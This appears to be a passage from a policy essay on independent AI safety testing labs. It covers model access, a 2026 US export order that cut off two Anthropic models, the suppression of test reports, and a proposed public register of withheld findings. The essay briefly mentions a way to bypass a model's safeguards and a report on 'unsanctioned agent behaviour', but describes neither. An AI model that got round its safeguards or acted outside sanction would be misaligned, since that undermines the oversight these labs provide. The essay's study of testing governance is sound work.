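Delay is probably the most useful of these tactics, because it looks like ordinary disorganisation. If the tests take 15 working days and the launch is 20 working days away, a company that takes ten to set up the testers' accounts has cut a third of the testing. The lab would tend to drop the slowest tests, such as those in which biologists work with the model over several days, and these may be the most informative.

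Every report should state when the lab received the model, which version it was, and which planned tests the lab couldn't finish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week before a release, compared with six months for GPT-4. Competition with Google and others would explain the shorter time even if OpenAI had no wish to hide flaws, but the public still needs to know when testing was rushed.

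### Voluntary access and the EU's exception

AISI relies on voluntary agreements for access to models, and American policy is similar. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can offer their most powerful models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, criticises companies for setting access terms ad hoc and differently for different outsiders.

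British ministers have not promised a new law on access. In September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told a committee chair only that "the full range of potential interventions" was under consideration.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, if the company's documents don't settle whether it is complying or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU. It can also appoint independent experts to test the model. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

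This removes the threat to end access, a company's best means of quietly influencing a lab. But the power belongs to a regulator, so a public lab would benefit only if the Commission appointed the lab's staff as experts. The Act also concerns models on the EU market, so it probably wouldn't help Europeans test a model that a company offered only to American customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September.

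### How Washington cut off two models

A government can block access to a model even if the company wants to grant it. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, which RUSI quotes, applied even to foreign nationals living in America and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

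The rule applied according to a person's nationality, wherever they worked. Read literally, it would have barred a British scientist at a laboratory near Chicago but not Xander Davies, the American who leads AISI's red team in London. Anthropic couldn't easily check the nationality of everyone on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans, as Stanciuc explains in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026).

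Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from finding weaknesses in software. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic said officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

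The block lasted less than three weeks. Officials first let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and Lutnick lifted the controls on both models a few days later. In return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to impose the controls again.

### Washington and AISI

White House officials targeted AISI in September, which Lutnick had not been doing in June. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic launched the model on 1 September without letting AISI test it, the first time it had left the institute out before a release. Politico then reported that the office of the US national cyber director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had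 tested them. The Greek news site Enikos relayed a senior official's statement that the aim was to secure American systems first.

The evidence doesn't support the suspicion that Anthropic was punishing AISI for a report it had recently published on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. No organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 at its launch, and Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access. OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

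The American request was partly reasonable. A model that can find security flaws in banking software is dangerous in anyone's hands, and a government will want to fix its own banks' software before it shares the model, even with an ally. The case is weaker if AISI has to wait until after the launch, because it then can't warn anyone beforehand. The need to secure American computers also doesn't explain why the British shouldn't test whether the same model helps people make pathogens.

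On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying he had spent weeks working with the American government and the companies "to retain access". But he warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

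The United States doesn't fund AISI or appoint its director, but it could still influence the institute. If AISI could lose access to American models by publishing a report critical of American policy, its managers would have a reason to tone the report down. There is no sign that this has happened. An international lab without the United States as a member would be in the same position, even if its council made good decisions.

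A British law on access would help only partly. Parliament could forbid companies to sell untested models in Britain, but if an American order barred a company from handing over a model, the company would have to withdraw it. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) describes a proposed EU law meant to keep access to important AI from depending on foreign governments. It is hard to see how a law could guarantee that unless Europe builds comparable models.

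An agreement with the American government would be more useful. It could exempt named testers from future export controls in return for security checks and a promise to tell that government about dangerous flaws first. The lab could also keep a small team in the United States and do more work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, although the most dangerous models may not be open-weight.

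### Who approves the report

Before a lab publishes its test results, companies have a fair claim to see a draft, since they can correct errors and repair flaws before attackers learn of them. But this right to comment could become a power to block publication.

In the late 1980s a drug company paid Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, to compare its thyroid medicine with cheaper versions. She found that they worked equally well. Her contract required the company's written consent to publish, and in January 1995 she had to withdraw the paper shortly before a journal was due to print it. It appeared in 1997. University contracts now commonly let the sponsor comment for a month or two but not block publication, which would be a sensible rule for an AI lab too.

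Ministers can also suppress a report without relying on a contract. CAISI has been silent since June 2026, when the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told it to stop publishing while the administration carried out Trump's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI and other companies had argued for preserving CAISI's role. The companies a lab tests may sometimes support its publishing more than its own government does.

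Official statistics offer a better model. Britain's Office for National Statistics announces its release dates in advance, and since 2017 ministers have not seen its figures before the public. If a report doesn't appear on the announced day, the public can see that it is late. These rules protect the figures better than the staff who produce them. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak job numbers, but the numbers were already public.

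Governments acting together can dilute a text even when no single government could suppress it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for 195 member states. Scientists write the long reports, but government representatives must approve the summary for policymakers line by line. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues attribute the findings' strong political support to this process. They also report accusations that compromise has made the IPCC too optimistic.

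Agreement is hard because so many governments take part. If each of the 195 governments independently has a 99% chance of accepting a given sentence, all of them will accept it only 14% of the time. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed charts from the summary that compared emissions from richer and poorer groups of countries, but the charts stayed in the full report. The scientists can at least refuse changes that contradict their evidence.

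A full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, and AISI is only three years old. Line-by-line approval would be too slow for test results, since the model would be out of use before governments agreed on the wording. It might suit an occasional summary of the findings.

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit. Pouget and colleagues note that its chair, Yoshua Bengio, had full editorial control. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts and record their disagreement. Ireland's representative recorded an objection to the tone as "excessively negative", but the text stayed as it was.

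Letting a minister or a company disagree in public, under its own name, without changing the findings is a good way to handle objections. But the findings then depend on the chair, whom one government chose, and another chair might have been too friendly to the companies. The report also relied on published sources, so Bengio didn't have to decide how to handle a company's secrets, as a testing lab regularly must.

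### Bengio's case for secrecy

Bengio's proposed labs would share their defensive methods only with each other. The argument is that attackers could practise against a published defence. For example, if a lab published software that detects AI-written computer viruses, a criminal could keep changing a virus until the software missed it. A hostile AI system could do the same thousands of times faster.

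But a secret defence may not work. A case from the 1990s supports both sides of the argument over secrecy. The US government was promoting Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones that would let officials with legal permission listen in. Its cipher was secret, so in 1993 the government invited five outside experts to examine it, and they found no practical way to break it. They seem to have been right, since cryptographers still couldn't break the full cipher after its publication in 1998. But in 1994 Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher testing a related device, discovered how users could defeat the feature that let officials listen, which the experts' report on the cipher hadn't covered.

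Secret reviewers can therefore answer the question they examine reliably and still miss a related flaw. More outsiders would probably find more flaws, but some of those outsiders would be criminals. Bengio's argument is strong for the working details of a defence and for prompts that produce an anthrax recipe. It is much weaker for the fact that a test took place, the outline of its method, or how often the model failed, because attackers gain little from that information and voters and hospital managers need it.

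### Reviewers, delays and a public register

A lab could keep dangerous details secret but let a few outside reviewers read everything. They would need security clearance, which would give governments a say in who is chosen. In an international lab, each member country could clear its own candidates, and three reviewers from different countries could examine each secret finding, so that no government could fill the panel with its supporters. The Clipper experience suggests that the reviewers should choose their own questions.

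The panel would publish a short verdict on whether the withheld evidence supports the lab's public conclusion. Readers would still have to trust three people they might not know, but that is better than trusting only the lab. The reviewers would come from the same small pool of specialists as the staff, so the same rules on shares and job offers should apply to them.

Delayed publication works well for flaws that companies can repair. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security holes in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, which gives the maker a reason to hurry. An AI lab could use the same period and let the reviewers extend it, but not on the company's word alone. Some details should stay secret permanently, because a prompt that no longer bypasses one chatbot's safeguards may still work on another.

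The lab could record every omission in a public register. These entries are invented:

| Model | What the lab withheld | Who asked | Reason | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prompts that defeat the safeguards | Lab | Would help attackers | 90 days |
| B | Overall score on a hacking test | Ministry | National security | 180 days |
| C | The developer's name | Company | Unreleased product | Launch day |

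An overall score is safer to publish than a list of prompts because it is much less useful to an attacker. A journalist who read the register would know to ask about model B, and could notice patterns, such as a ministry that asks for secrecy only about domestic models.

The number of entries in the register would alone show whether someone is extending the deadlines. If the lab delays n findings a year by d days each, about n × d ÷ 365 should be waiting at any time. With 40 findings a year and a 90-day delay, that is roughly ten, so 30 entries would mean that deadlines are being extended.

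Staff should be able to report an entry missing from the register. AISI's employees work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint, and those agreements should let them speak to the cleared reviewers without asking a manager. The register needs to be kept by someone outside the lab's chain of command, such as a national auditor or, for an international lab, an office in a second country. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, and White House officials told it to take the announcement down.
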